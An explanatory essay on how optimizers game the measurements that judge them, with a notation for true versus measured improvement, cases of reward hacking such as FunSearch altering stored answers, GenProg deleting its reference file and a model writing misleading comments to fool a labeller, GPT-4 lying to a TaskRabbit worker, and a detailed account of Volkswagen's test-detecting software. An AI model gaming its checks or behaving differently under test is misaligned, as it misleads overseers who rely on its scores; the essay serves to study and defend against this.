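# How optimized systems in real use gamed the measurements they were judged by

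## From the quantity people want to the number that is optimized

Gaming a measurement means improving the number used to judge a system without a matching improvement in what that number stands for. The practice is older than computers. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings. Many systems today are adjusted to improve or control such numbers. Engineers tune engine software until a car passes its emissions test, programs adjust a plant's valves to hold a sensor reading steady, and video services choose what to show next by counting the minutes people watch. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, now corrects coding agents' scores for gaming.

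### The measurement path

In an invented workshop, sanding fills the air with dust. The owner installs fans and a program that learns to run them, and rewards the program for low dust readings. The owner wants less dust in the air that the workers breathe, so the amount of dust in that air is the target quantity. A sensor on the wall shines light through a sample of air and turns the scattered light into a voltage. A computer writes one reading a minute to a log, which is called the record. An exclusion rule drops some of the readings, such as those from the hour when cleaners sweep the floor, and a formula turns the rest into a single figure, such as the day's average. The figure goes to the optimizer, which is whatever changes the system to improve that figure. In the workshop the optimizer is the learning program, but in other cases it could be a search program or a firm and its engineers.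 The measurement path is the chain from the target quantity to the figure.

Instrument makers use a similar but narrower idea. JCGM's *measuring chain* entry, part of the international vocabulary of metrology, describes the single path of a signal from a sensor to an output element, such as from a microphone through an attenuator, filter and amplifier to a voltmeter. In Electropedia's *measuring chain* (2001) entry, the last element can be a recording or storage device. That is a reasonable place for an instrument maker to stop, but anyone who uses the result to pay or train a system must also consider the exclusion rule and the formula, which come after the storage device and can both be gamed.

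In the workshop, every link between the dust in the air and the final figure can be gamed. A fan pointed at the sensor gives it clean air while the far end of the room stays dusty. A program with write access to the log could change the entries. If sweeping hours do not count, a foreman can record the dustiest sanding as sweeping. The formula can be gamed without dishonesty. If it used the median instead of the average, the program could let dust build up for eleven hours a day without affecting the figure, because a median does not depend on how bad the worse half of the minutes are.

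### A notation, and some small numbers

Let V be the true improvement in the target quantity and M the improvement that comes out at the end of the path. Their difference is the error e, so that

M = V + e.

The error e includes everything that makes the measurement M differ from the true value V, such as random noise, slow sensor drift, dropped readings, or a misplaced fan. The optimizer's actions can change both V and e, but it has access only to M.

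Suppose the fan program has 10 kilowatt-hours a day to use. Each kilowatt-hour used by the roof extractors lowers the dust everywhere by 1 unit. Each kilowatt-hour used by a small fan beside the sensor lowers the reading by 4 units but doesn't change the amount of dust in the room. If all the energy goes to the extractors, V is 10, e is 0 and M is 10. If it is split evenly, V is 5, e is 20 and M is 25. If it all goes to the small fan, V is 0, e is 40 and M is 40. Ranking the three plans by M puts them in exactly the wrong order, because a kilowatt-hour can raise e by four times as much as it can raise V. The program can arrive at the worst plan without any concept of a sensor, just by trying different plans and keeping those with a higher M.

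How hard the optimizer selects matters as much as the prices. Suppose a search program tries 100 fan settings. In 99 of them, e is 0 and V is spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the remaining one, the fan happens to blow on the sensor, V is 1, and e is 15.

| Settings kept, by M | Average V | Average e | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Best 10 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 10.2 |
| Best 1 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

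Tightening the selection from 50 to 10 improves the air, but tightening it further to one ruins it, even though M rises with each row of the table. A measurement can therefore work well for years under a weak optimizer and fail as soon as a stronger one is used. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments with a similar pattern, in which the true reward and its stand-in rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the stand-in kept rising.

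By their test, such a reversal is possible if one course of action scores higher than another but serves the true goal less well. This happens when a householder who cares equally about three rooms rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both other rooms, which the householder would have liked twice as much. They prove that if the robot may choose any course of action, including ones that involve chance, a reversal is always possible unless one of the two quantities never varies or both rank everything identically. The test is strict, and it settles only whether a reversal exists. Whether an optimizer finds it depends on costs like those of the two fans.

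In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study how much harm hard selection does. They write the measurement M as the goal G plus an error ξ, and calculate the expected goal among cases where M exceeds an ever higher bar. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more, the expected goal keeps rising with the bar. For example, if G and ξ are independent with variances of 4 and 1, the expected goal is about four fifths of the bar, however high the bar is. But as the bar rises, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, so M becomes nearly useless for ranking them.

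The result is different when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. In one worked example, large errors also tend to accompany small values of the goal, and for one choice of parameters, each doubling of the selection threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter. These results apply to selection from a fixed pool of cases. An optimizer that can discover new ways to increase the error adds extreme errors to the pool, which is a reason to take the heavy-tailed case seriously.

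### Wrong target, corrupted reading, faulty sensor

A high M with a low V can come about in different ways, and the most famous example is not a measurement failure. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing. The trained agent instead steered into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish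 the course.

All of that took place in a simulation. The boat did hit those targets, and the game counted them correctly. A better counter would not have helped, because the researchers had chosen the wrong quantity.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that is supposed to reach an address. It discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Arrival was the right target, but the car's own actions made the reading of it false. The same problem occurs with defeat devices in cars and with robots whose grasps only look successful on camera.

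A sensor can also simply be wrong. In metrology, an influence quantity is one that doesn't change the quantity being measured but does change the relation between the indication and the result, according to NPL India, the Indian national measurement laboratory. An example would be damp air that makes a dust sensor read low. As long as the optimizer's actions are unrelated to the humidity, calibration can deal with e. But if a humidifier is connected to the fan program, a search can find and use the same fault, even though nobody intended it.

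We can classify a case by asking whether M would still have been high if the sensor, the log and the arithmetic had all been perfect. If so, the target was badly chosen and needs replacing. If M would have dropped, the next question is whether the optimizer's actions changed the error e. If they did, the measurement path needs protection; if not, the sensor needs repair.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the boat race and a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower into one mathematical framework rather than separating them. In this framework, each situation has a true reward and an observed one, and the observed rewards alone are not enough to tell which readings are corrupted. For any world that produces a given set of readings, one can describe a second world with identical readings in which every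 true reward is reversed. The robot observes the maximum reward in the shower and a lower one for baking cakes. From these readings alone, it cannot rule out that its owner wants it to take showers and that the cake reading is the corrupted one. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every strategy has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst strategy. Solving this requires information from another source, such as an independent check, which is a second measurement of the target quantity that does not affect the optimizer's reward and that the optimizer cannot easily influence.

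The literature has several names for this problem. Goodhart's law is named after a remark that Charles Goodhart made about monetary economics in 1975. Its popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Majka and El-Mhamdi trace to Keith Hoskin, crediting Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome, which includes the boat's behaviour. Reward tampering is a narrower term that excludes the boat. Everitt and colleagues use it for cases where an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward, either by changing the reward function or by feeding it false information.

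Beyond that, usage varies. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) treats subverting several measurements at once as a type of specification gaming. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reserves "measurement tampering" for interference with sensors and data collection, and "reward tampering" for interference with the calculation. Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". Stating which link failed avoids most of the confusion.

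### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the clearest early case on real hardware. The goal was to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The experiment used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A genetic algorithm proposed switch settings, the board turned each proposal into a physical circuit in under a millisecond, and the algorithm recombined the settings that scored best.

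The scoring went as follows. After a pause of 5 milliseconds for the electronics to settle, a converter turned the frequency of the circuit's output into a voltage, and a computer took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds. The record thus covered 2 milliseconds. From it the computer worked out the average amplitude a, the average frequency f, and the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample. Above 60 hertz the score was

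a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|),

with k a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is right, and the ratio rewards steadiness. At 60 hertz or below, the score was a alone. This cut-off worked as an exclusion rule: it kept the hum of the British mains, at 50 hertz, from passing as oscillation. The amplitude term was a concession. In preliminary runs that rewarded only genuine oscillation the search never got started, so Layzell gave credit for any output, noise included.

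Some circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when viewed on an oscilloscope. Their signals measured 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency jumped around. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Printed tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. The output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits rose when someone brought a hand close to them.

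In the notation above, V is how well a circuit generates its own 25-kilohertz rhythm, and for these circuits nearly all of M was e. The converter's output correctly matched the frequency that reached it. The error came from the record, which at 2 milliseconds was too short to show that the signal wandered, and from the formula, which gave credit for amplitude whatever its source. The designers had foreseen and excluded the signal from the mains, but had not foreseen signals from the computers. The genuine oscillators reached at least 100 millivolts, so a rule that gave no credit for frequency when the amplitude was below that level would have excluded the radios.

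This was a physical laboratory experiment whose circuits were never deployed, and the harm was some wasted evolutionary search. It is still stronger evidence than a simulated example, because no programmer had put radio waves into the set-up for a search to find. Other circuits from the same research also depended on their surroundings. Some true oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains, and some earlier circuits worked only while the oscilloscope used to inspect them was plugged in.

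Retellings have simplified the story. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single circuit with a near-perfect score. In the original account, "some" high-scoring circuits picked up radio signals, and 10 of the project's 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

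## Deciding whether a reported case is real

Stories about gamed measurements change as people repeat them, as the story of the evolved radio did. Anyone who wants to learn from a reported case can ask five questions about it:

1. Was the system in real use, in a physical experiment or in a simulation?
2. Who or what did the optimizing?
3. Which link of the measurement path did the optimizer exploit?
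4. Does a second measurement show that the target quantity did not improve?
5. Does the report come from someone who saw the system or its data?

### Using the questions

People depend on the result of a deployment. A physical experiment uses real hardware, but nobody depends on its result. In a simulation, a program computes the surroundings, and an optimizer can exploit mistakes in that program that don't exist outside it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They argue that such cases still matter because the underlying fault is a false assumption by the designer, and designers of real systems make those too. For example, someone building a traffic router might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. A simulated case is therefore a useful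 warning, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular real system has such a hole or how much searching it would take to find it.

Research software is harder to classify as real use or simulation. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, looks for mathematical results by having a language model write programs and an automatic evaluator score them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system had found where the computer stored the correct answer in memory and had changed that memory to make the answer easier to match. The system changed real memory, but nobody was relying on its output, so a test like this belongs with the simulations when judging what happens in real use.

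Readers can easily mistake who did the optimizing. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers. During the test, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone, and that one of them clicked the links and typed the text. Media reports nevertheless presented this as a machine hiring a human on its own initiative. The model did come up with the lie itself, but nothing reported about the test suggests that it was raising a score, so the episode isn't a case of gaming a measurement.

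A case from NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, shows why a second measurement matters. Researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and the agent was scored as succeeding in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. The researchers then looked at a second measurement, the record of the agent's moves, and found that it had stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees every monster change shape at each step, and eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The success check looked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it counted the hallucination as a success.

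In another case, the measurement was correct but the system's strategy was unwelcome. A learned controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields, kept the plasma stable by using coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again, and the researchers retrained the controller without those coils. A perfect sensor would have given the same high score because the plasma really was stable, so the fault was a missing constraint.

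A paper that prints its scoring rule and readings lets other people check the story. A participant's recollection is weaker evidence, and a retelling adds none, however often it appears. When Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, they acknowledged that people usually pass them on orally, so "we do not know to what extent they are true".

### The vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

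In one of the most repeated stories, the owner of a Roomba robot vacuum connected a neural network to it so that it would learn to navigate without bumping into things. The owner set up a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that Krakovna and colleagues wrote about, traces the story to one tweet by an account named Custard Smingleigh and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on. The tweet, the blog and the list therefore count as a single report. The list's column for a video or image is empty for this entry.

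The hardware makes the story plausible. In *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba*, Chuchro (2022) describes the bumper sensors as being in front. In Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*, one of the Roomba's designers explains that the body is round, with the drive wheels on its diameter, partly to keep it from getting stuck. A robot of that shape should be able to reverse without much trouble. However, neither source is connected to the experiment itself.

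If the Roomba story is true, a learning algorithm on a physical robot exploited a gap in the robot's sensor coverage. Bumpers all the way round would have lowered the score, so it counts as gaming the measurement. But the tweet, as the list quotes it, gives no separate count of collisions. Suppose the Roomba used to hit ten things an hour and the bumpers now register none. If it still hits ten things with its back, the measured improvement M is 10, the real improvement V is 0 and the difference e is 10. If it has learned to reverse neatly around the furniture, M is still 10, but V is 10 and e is 0. The bumpers give the same reading in both cases, but a few minutes of video would show which one happened.

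The source is a first-hand but pseudonymous account with no code, log or footage, so a fair grade is "plausible and unconfirmed". The story is a good explanation of what an uncovered sensor can do, but it shouldn't count as evidence that learning algorithms have done this on real hardware.

### What the published collections contain

Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. Four describe surprising strategies in games and one describes a discovery in quantum optics, rather than failures. Only two, the evolved radio and the tokamak, involve physical hardware beyond ordinary computers. Both were already public, so none of the 16 new accounts involves such hardware. None of the 26 concerns a product that customers were using.

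In seven of the anecdotes, the optimizer fooled the system meant to measure or judge its work. The radio circuits exploited a physical reading, and a simulated claw exploited a camera view. The other five cases, including FunSearch and NetHack, involve software checks. In another of the five, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that falsely described simple code as requiring impressive skills, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

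Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 examples in 2020. The copy of the list in *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62, the latest from 2021. At least four involve real hardware: the radio, the vacuum cleaner, a Lego robot, and a circuit that worked only because of a logic gate that wasn't connected to the rest of it. The Lego robot was rewarded for staying on a track, and it learned to back up along a straight stretch instead of following the curve. The reading was accurate, since the robot did stay on the track, but the target was badly chosen. The circuit did its job, so only the radio and the vacuum cleaner are clear cases of a gamed reading on real hardware. A few entries about robot arms don't make clear whether the arm was real.

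In about a dozen of the 62 cases, the system succeeded by fooling a sensor or judge or by tampering with a record. One case comes from GenProg, a program that uses an evolutionary algorithm to repair other software. Its evaluators compared the repaired program's output with a file of correct output, and GenProg deleted the file and had the repaired program output nothing.

| | Dharna and colleagues | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
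|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 62 |
| Physical hardware | 2 | at least 4 |
| Product in public use | 0 | 1 |
| Fooled sensor, record or judge | 7 | about 12 |
| Fooled physical sensor | 1 | at least 2 |

These counts depend partly on judgement, especially about what qualifies as a fooled judge. The only product in public use is the video game Elite Dangerous, whose computer-controlled characters began making overpowered weapons. The explanation quoted in the list is a networking fault, and the entry mentions no score that the characters were trying to raise. So neither collection contains a clear case of a deployed system gaming its measurement, although such cases exist, including Volkswagen's diesel cars and Cursor's coding model Composer.

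### Which failures people hear about

The way people collected these cases favours failures that are funny and easy to picture over ones that make dull stories, such as a controller learning to exploit a sensor that reads 2 percent low. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, and supplied a sample anecdote to show the "surprise factor" they wanted. They also approached researchers who had told them such stories before, for instance over drinks at a conference. A commenter on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the DeepMind list, noted that recent attention had brought in new submissions.

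Failures in production are hard to hear about for other reasons. A firm that describes one may attract lawsuits, inform its competitors and teach its users the loophole. The firm may also never notice the failure. In an experiment with the video game StarCraft II, researchers saw rewards rising and thought their agents were learning to fight. They had to look at the agents' behaviour to find that the agents had left the area where the learning program controlled them, which handed the battle to the game's own, fairly competent AI. Researchers can watch a simulated battle as often as they like, but a plant operator or an advertiser often has no record of the target quantity other than the one the optimizer has been working on.

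Suppose optimizers game 50 of 1,000 simulations, and researchers publish half of those cases. Optimizers also game 20 of 200 deployed systems, but the firms publish only one case. Readers then see 25 simulated cases and one deployed case, although gaming was twice as common in deployment. Published collections can therefore establish that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, and the scarcity of deployed cases in them is not evidence that deployed systems are safe.

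### Whether cases designed by people count

Asking for surprising cases also leaves out gaming that somebody planned. Volkswagen's engineers can't have been surprised by software they wrote to recognise an emissions test. People disagree about whether a case like that belongs in the same discussion as the evolved radio.

One side regards the emissions case purely as fraud. The engineers knew what the test was for, understood that passing it was different from having clean exhaust, and chose to deceive. A search program has no such understanding or intent, so on this view we can learn nothing about optimizers from the behaviour of a dishonest firm.

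The other side thinks the pressure matters more than the intention. If a firm, an engineer and an algorithm all gain from the same number, they will tend to find the same weakness in how people measure it. The definition used by Krakovna and colleagues covers people too, and one of their examples is a student who copies another student's homework. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that the appearance of reward hacking in so many domains suggests the problem may be deep and general, and predicted that it would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

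Dharna and colleagues add that different methods keep producing similar tricks. In the 1990s, simulated creatures selected for speed evolved to be tall and rigid and scored by falling over. Reinforcement learning later produced very similar bodies. An evolutionary search made a six-legged robot travel upside down without using its feet, and a simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning slid along on its hips.

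This is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters little. It is weaker evidence about whether algorithms find the same ways to game a measurement that firms do. Testing that would require a case in which people and a program with access only to the score had gamed the same measurement, and neither collection contains one.

There is also reason to expect engineers and automated searches to game tests differently. Engineers can read the test procedure and plan two changes that help only when made together. Suppose that recognising a test has no benefit by itself, and that switching off a pollution control fails the test unless the software can recognise it. An engineer who understands this can make both changes, while a search that alters one setting at a time and keeps only improvements will make neither. But a search will also try settings that no engineer would think of, which is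 how circuits came to pick up radio signals from nearby computers.

A case in which people deliberately gamed a measurement shows that the measurement had a weakness in real use, that exploiting it was worth someone's effort, and how long inspectors took to notice. It is only weak evidence that a learning algorithm would find the same weakness unaided. A case in which an algorithm did the optimizing shows that gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive, but if it happened in a simulation, the weakness may not exist elsewhere.

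Someone building a measurement can learn from both kinds of case, because an independent check exposes the gap between M and V whether a firm or a search program caused it. Fines can deter a firm, but a search program responds only to penalties included in its score.

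## Testing a machine that can recognise the test

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software weakened the pollution controls once it had ruled out an emissions test. The optimizer in this case was a firm and its engineers. The evidence is unusually complete because one group of researchers measured the excess pollution on the road, another read the code that caused it, and the company admitted using it. Other manufacturers' cars contained less obvious devices, and an English court spent much of 2025 and 2026 deciding which were illegal.

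### Twenty minutes on rollers

The pollutants are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm human health and help to form ground-level ozone. A new car model must pass an emissions test before its manufacturer can sell it in the European Union. For the cars discussed here, that test was the New European Driving Cycle. The English judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026) describes how the test works.

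Technicians leave the car for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30 °C. They then run it on rollers that imitate the load of a road, while a driver follows a set speed pattern on a monitor. The pattern has four identical 195-second stretches of town driving, never faster than 50 km/h, and a 400-second stretch that reaches 120 km/h. The whole test covers 11 kilometres in 1,180 seconds. Exhaust gas collects in a bag, and the laboratory divides the mass of each pollutant by the distance driven. It multiplies the result by one factor for the extra pollution released when the soot filter burns itself clean, and by another for wear over the car's life. The final NOx figure may not exceed 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard, or 80 under the later Euro 6.

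The test is meant to control the NOx that cars emit on the road, but it leaves out everything a car emits outside the 20-minute test. Both sides in the English case agreed that the limits applied only during the test. The main protection outside it was a ban on defeat devices.

A fixed driving pattern lets any laboratory repeat the test and compare one car with another, but it also lets manufacturers know what the car will be doing at every second. In the 1990s, when the European Parliament was working on its first ban on defeat devices, one of its committees wrote that "manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle".

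They have reason to do so because every way of controlling NOx costs something:

- Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some exhaust back into the engine. This lowers the combustion temperature, so less NOx forms, but the engine produces more soot and uses more fuel.
- A NOx trap stores the gases and needs regular cleaning, for which the engine burns extra fuel.
- Selective catalytic reduction sprays a urea solution, often sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Somebody has to refill the tank.

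A computer called the engine control unit adjusts these systems from moment to moment. It already reads the car's speed, temperatures, air pressure and pedal positions, so it can recognise a test without any extra sensor.

A single signal can be enough to make a machine behave differently in a test than in real use. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. Laboratories tested the cars with the air conditioning off, so the excess did not show up. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

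### How the Volkswagen software worked

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed Volkswagen's software from copies of the engine computer's program, known as firmware images, and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch made the computer and apparently wrote all of its code, while carmakers set the numerical values for each model. The documents call the test detector the "acoustic condition". It worked like this:

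1. When the engine started, the program checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start met these conditions, and the program then assumed that a test was under way.
2. Once the car passed a set speed, the program began to track time and distance.
3. For each official test that it knew, the program held two curves, giving the shortest and longest distance a car on that test could have covered by each moment. If the real distance fell outside the two curves, the program ruled out that test for the rest of the drive.
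4. When it had ruled out every test on its list, it switched the engine to its road settings.

A car has covered about 4 kilometres by the 780th second of the European test. A commuter averaging 60 km/h would have covered 13, far outside any curves that closely bound the test's distance over time. The program could also switch to road settings after the engine had turned a set number of times, or a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough.

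Volkswagen could lose its approval if the detector classified a test as an ordinary drive. The opposite error only meant that the car ran cleanly for a while, so the program treated each drive as a test until it found evidence otherwise.

The distance curves first appear in firmware from May 2007, with five pairs at first, then seven, and eventually ten. Some later curves were so loose that one pair fitted ten official tests, and presumably many ordinary drives. In firmware from December 2014, the program also ruled out the tests with the loosest curves if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, since a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to turn corners. By then, California's regulator had begun to investigate Volkswagen.

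The detector's result changed how much fuel was injected and how much exhaust was recirculated, and in some versions it also affected control of the soot filter and the urea system. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. One likely motive was to make the soot filter last longer, since recirculating less exhaust produced less soot. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, when the rules required 120,000.

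### Searching the firmware

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program, CurveDiff, that could find the same trick in other firmware without running it. Bosch's operating system has a function that reads a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff looks for places where the firmware calls this function twice, with the same time but different curves, and then compares both results with a single distance. This pattern suggests that the firmware is checking whether the car's distance lies between an upper and a lower curve. CurveDiff extracts the two curves and checks whether each published test cycle fits between them. It ignores the last tenth of each cycle, because some firmware switched to road settings shortly before the end.

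The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images from Volkswagen's repair portal and from tuning enthusiasts. It successfully analysed 924 and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, or 44 percent. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the others, the curves had been filled with values that no drive could match, which turned the check off. The detector could affect exhaust recirculation in at least 268 of the 406 images, and the researchers confirmed that it changed the settings in 247.

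The 44 percent is a share of the images the team could get, many of them for the same few models, so it doesn't measure the share of Volkswagen's cars. Code also can't show how much a car emits. Some images from as late as October 2016, a year after the scandal broke, still held curves that fitted official tests, but other conditions in the software may have stopped them from having any effect. The study is strongest in showing the mechanism. Higher emissions on the road can have many causes, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for storing the distance profiles of official emissions tests.

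CurveDiff cannot find devices that ignore the driving pattern, but the team found one by hand in the Fiat 500X. Its firmware had two sets of rules for cleaning the NOx trap, labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". The European test lasts 1,180 seconds. The homologation rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, and only before the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, the car switched to the real-driving rules and cleaned the trap less often.

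In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run emission controls only during one. A timer keeps emissions low for longer than the test lasts, without having to detect the test. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study appeared, but the researchers note that their findings agree with tests by the German vehicle authority.

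### Measuring at the tailpipe

Discovering Volkswagen's device did not depend on reading any code. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, asked West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. At the time, US rules did not require anyone to check such cars on the road. The university's engine research centre, CAFEE, proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to a presentation by the centre (CAFEE, 2019).

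Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, which they call A, B and C, for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They rented two, borrowed the third from a private owner, and checked all three for fault codes. Each car carried a Horiba OBS-2200, a portable gas analyser connected to the exhaust, on five California routes that covered a motorway, three city centres and a mountain road. Car B also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's regulator also tested cars A and B on rollers. The legal limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

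| Car | NOx control | On rollers | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | NOx trap | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea system | about 0.4 of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea system | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The road tests started with a warm engine, which normally lowers emissions, so cold starts could not explain the gap. Faulty instruments were also unlikely to explain it, because the team had compared the portable analyser with the laboratory's equipment. Car C's results suggest that the available technology could keep a heavier car within the limit on most roads.

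Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Their data showed a large gap between M and V but not what caused it. On the long trip, car B averaged six times the emissions limit but met it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. An engineer who had seen only these results might have suspected that the control system worked poorly on hills and in traffic.

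The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. California's regulator pursued the matter, and on September 18, 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation. Within days, as Scientific American reported, the company admitted that 11 million of its diesels worldwide had the software. The distance curves had first appeared in the firmware more than eight years earlier.

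### Moving the test onto the road

European regulators responded by adding a road test with portable instruments, called Real Driving Emissions, to the approval process. It began as a monitoring exercise in April 2016, and from September 2017 manufacturers had to carry it out for every new approval. The car carries an analyser while driving in ordinary traffic, so its software has no fixed speed pattern to recognise. This defeats the tricks described above fairly well. The test lasts at least 90 minutes, so Fiat's timer would run out with more than an hour left. Volkswagen's curves would not fit a trip whose speed depends on traffic lights and other drivers.

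But the rules still define what counts as a valid trip. Cockerill lists the main conditions:

- about a third of the trip each in town, on rural roads and on motorways, with at least 16 kilometres of each
- a total of 90 to 120 minutes
- an average of 15 to 40 km/h in town, including stops
- a speed normally no higher than 145 km/h
- no more than 100 metres' difference in altitude between start and finish
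- temperatures within a set range, though a wider one than in the laboratory

These conditions also exclude some driving from the test, and manufacturers know them in advance. Car C met the limit on four routes but exceeded it tenfold on the fifth, which included a mountain, so its result depended on the choice of route. A manufacturer could still weaken the emission controls in weather too cold for a valid test, or after two hours of driving.

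The other weakness is the conformity factor, which regulators multiply by the laboratory limit to set the limit on the road. If the factor were 1.5, a car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 120 on the road and pass. A manufacturer that tunes its cars to just pass will treat 120 as the real limit. Regulators have lowered these factors over time.

Authorities have also begun to ask manufacturers what the software does. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to describe their normal emissions strategy and any "auxiliary" strategy that replaces it in particular conditions. Under a 2025 regulation for the coming Euro 7 standard, they can leave an auxiliary strategy out of the detailed file if it does not push emissions over the limits while it is active. This saves authorities a lot of paperwork, but it relies on manufacturers to judge correctly which strategies are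 harmless.

In the English trial, experts restored the original software in a set of sample cars and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. Even then, according to the court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), no method of isolating the effect of one software setting on NOx was entirely satisfactory. A road test can show that a car emits a lot of NOx much more easily than it can show why. The sample cars dated from 2012 to 2017, so the trial provides little evidence of how clean the cars approved under the road test have been.

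### What counts as a defeat device

After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average they emitted more than six times the amount allowed, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The British tests found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's. But many cars reduced exhaust recirculation outside a certain temperature range, an arrangement known as a thermal window. Manufacturers said this prevented soot deposits in the cold.

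About 1.6 million owners sued in England, and the High Court heard test cases against five lead manufacturers: Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The owners alleged roughly 40 different devices, none the same as Volkswagen's. Lady Justice Cockerill gave judgment on July 10, 2026.

The regulation defines a defeat device as a part of the design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" for the purpose of changing how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The parties disagreed about how much weight to give the word "purpose".

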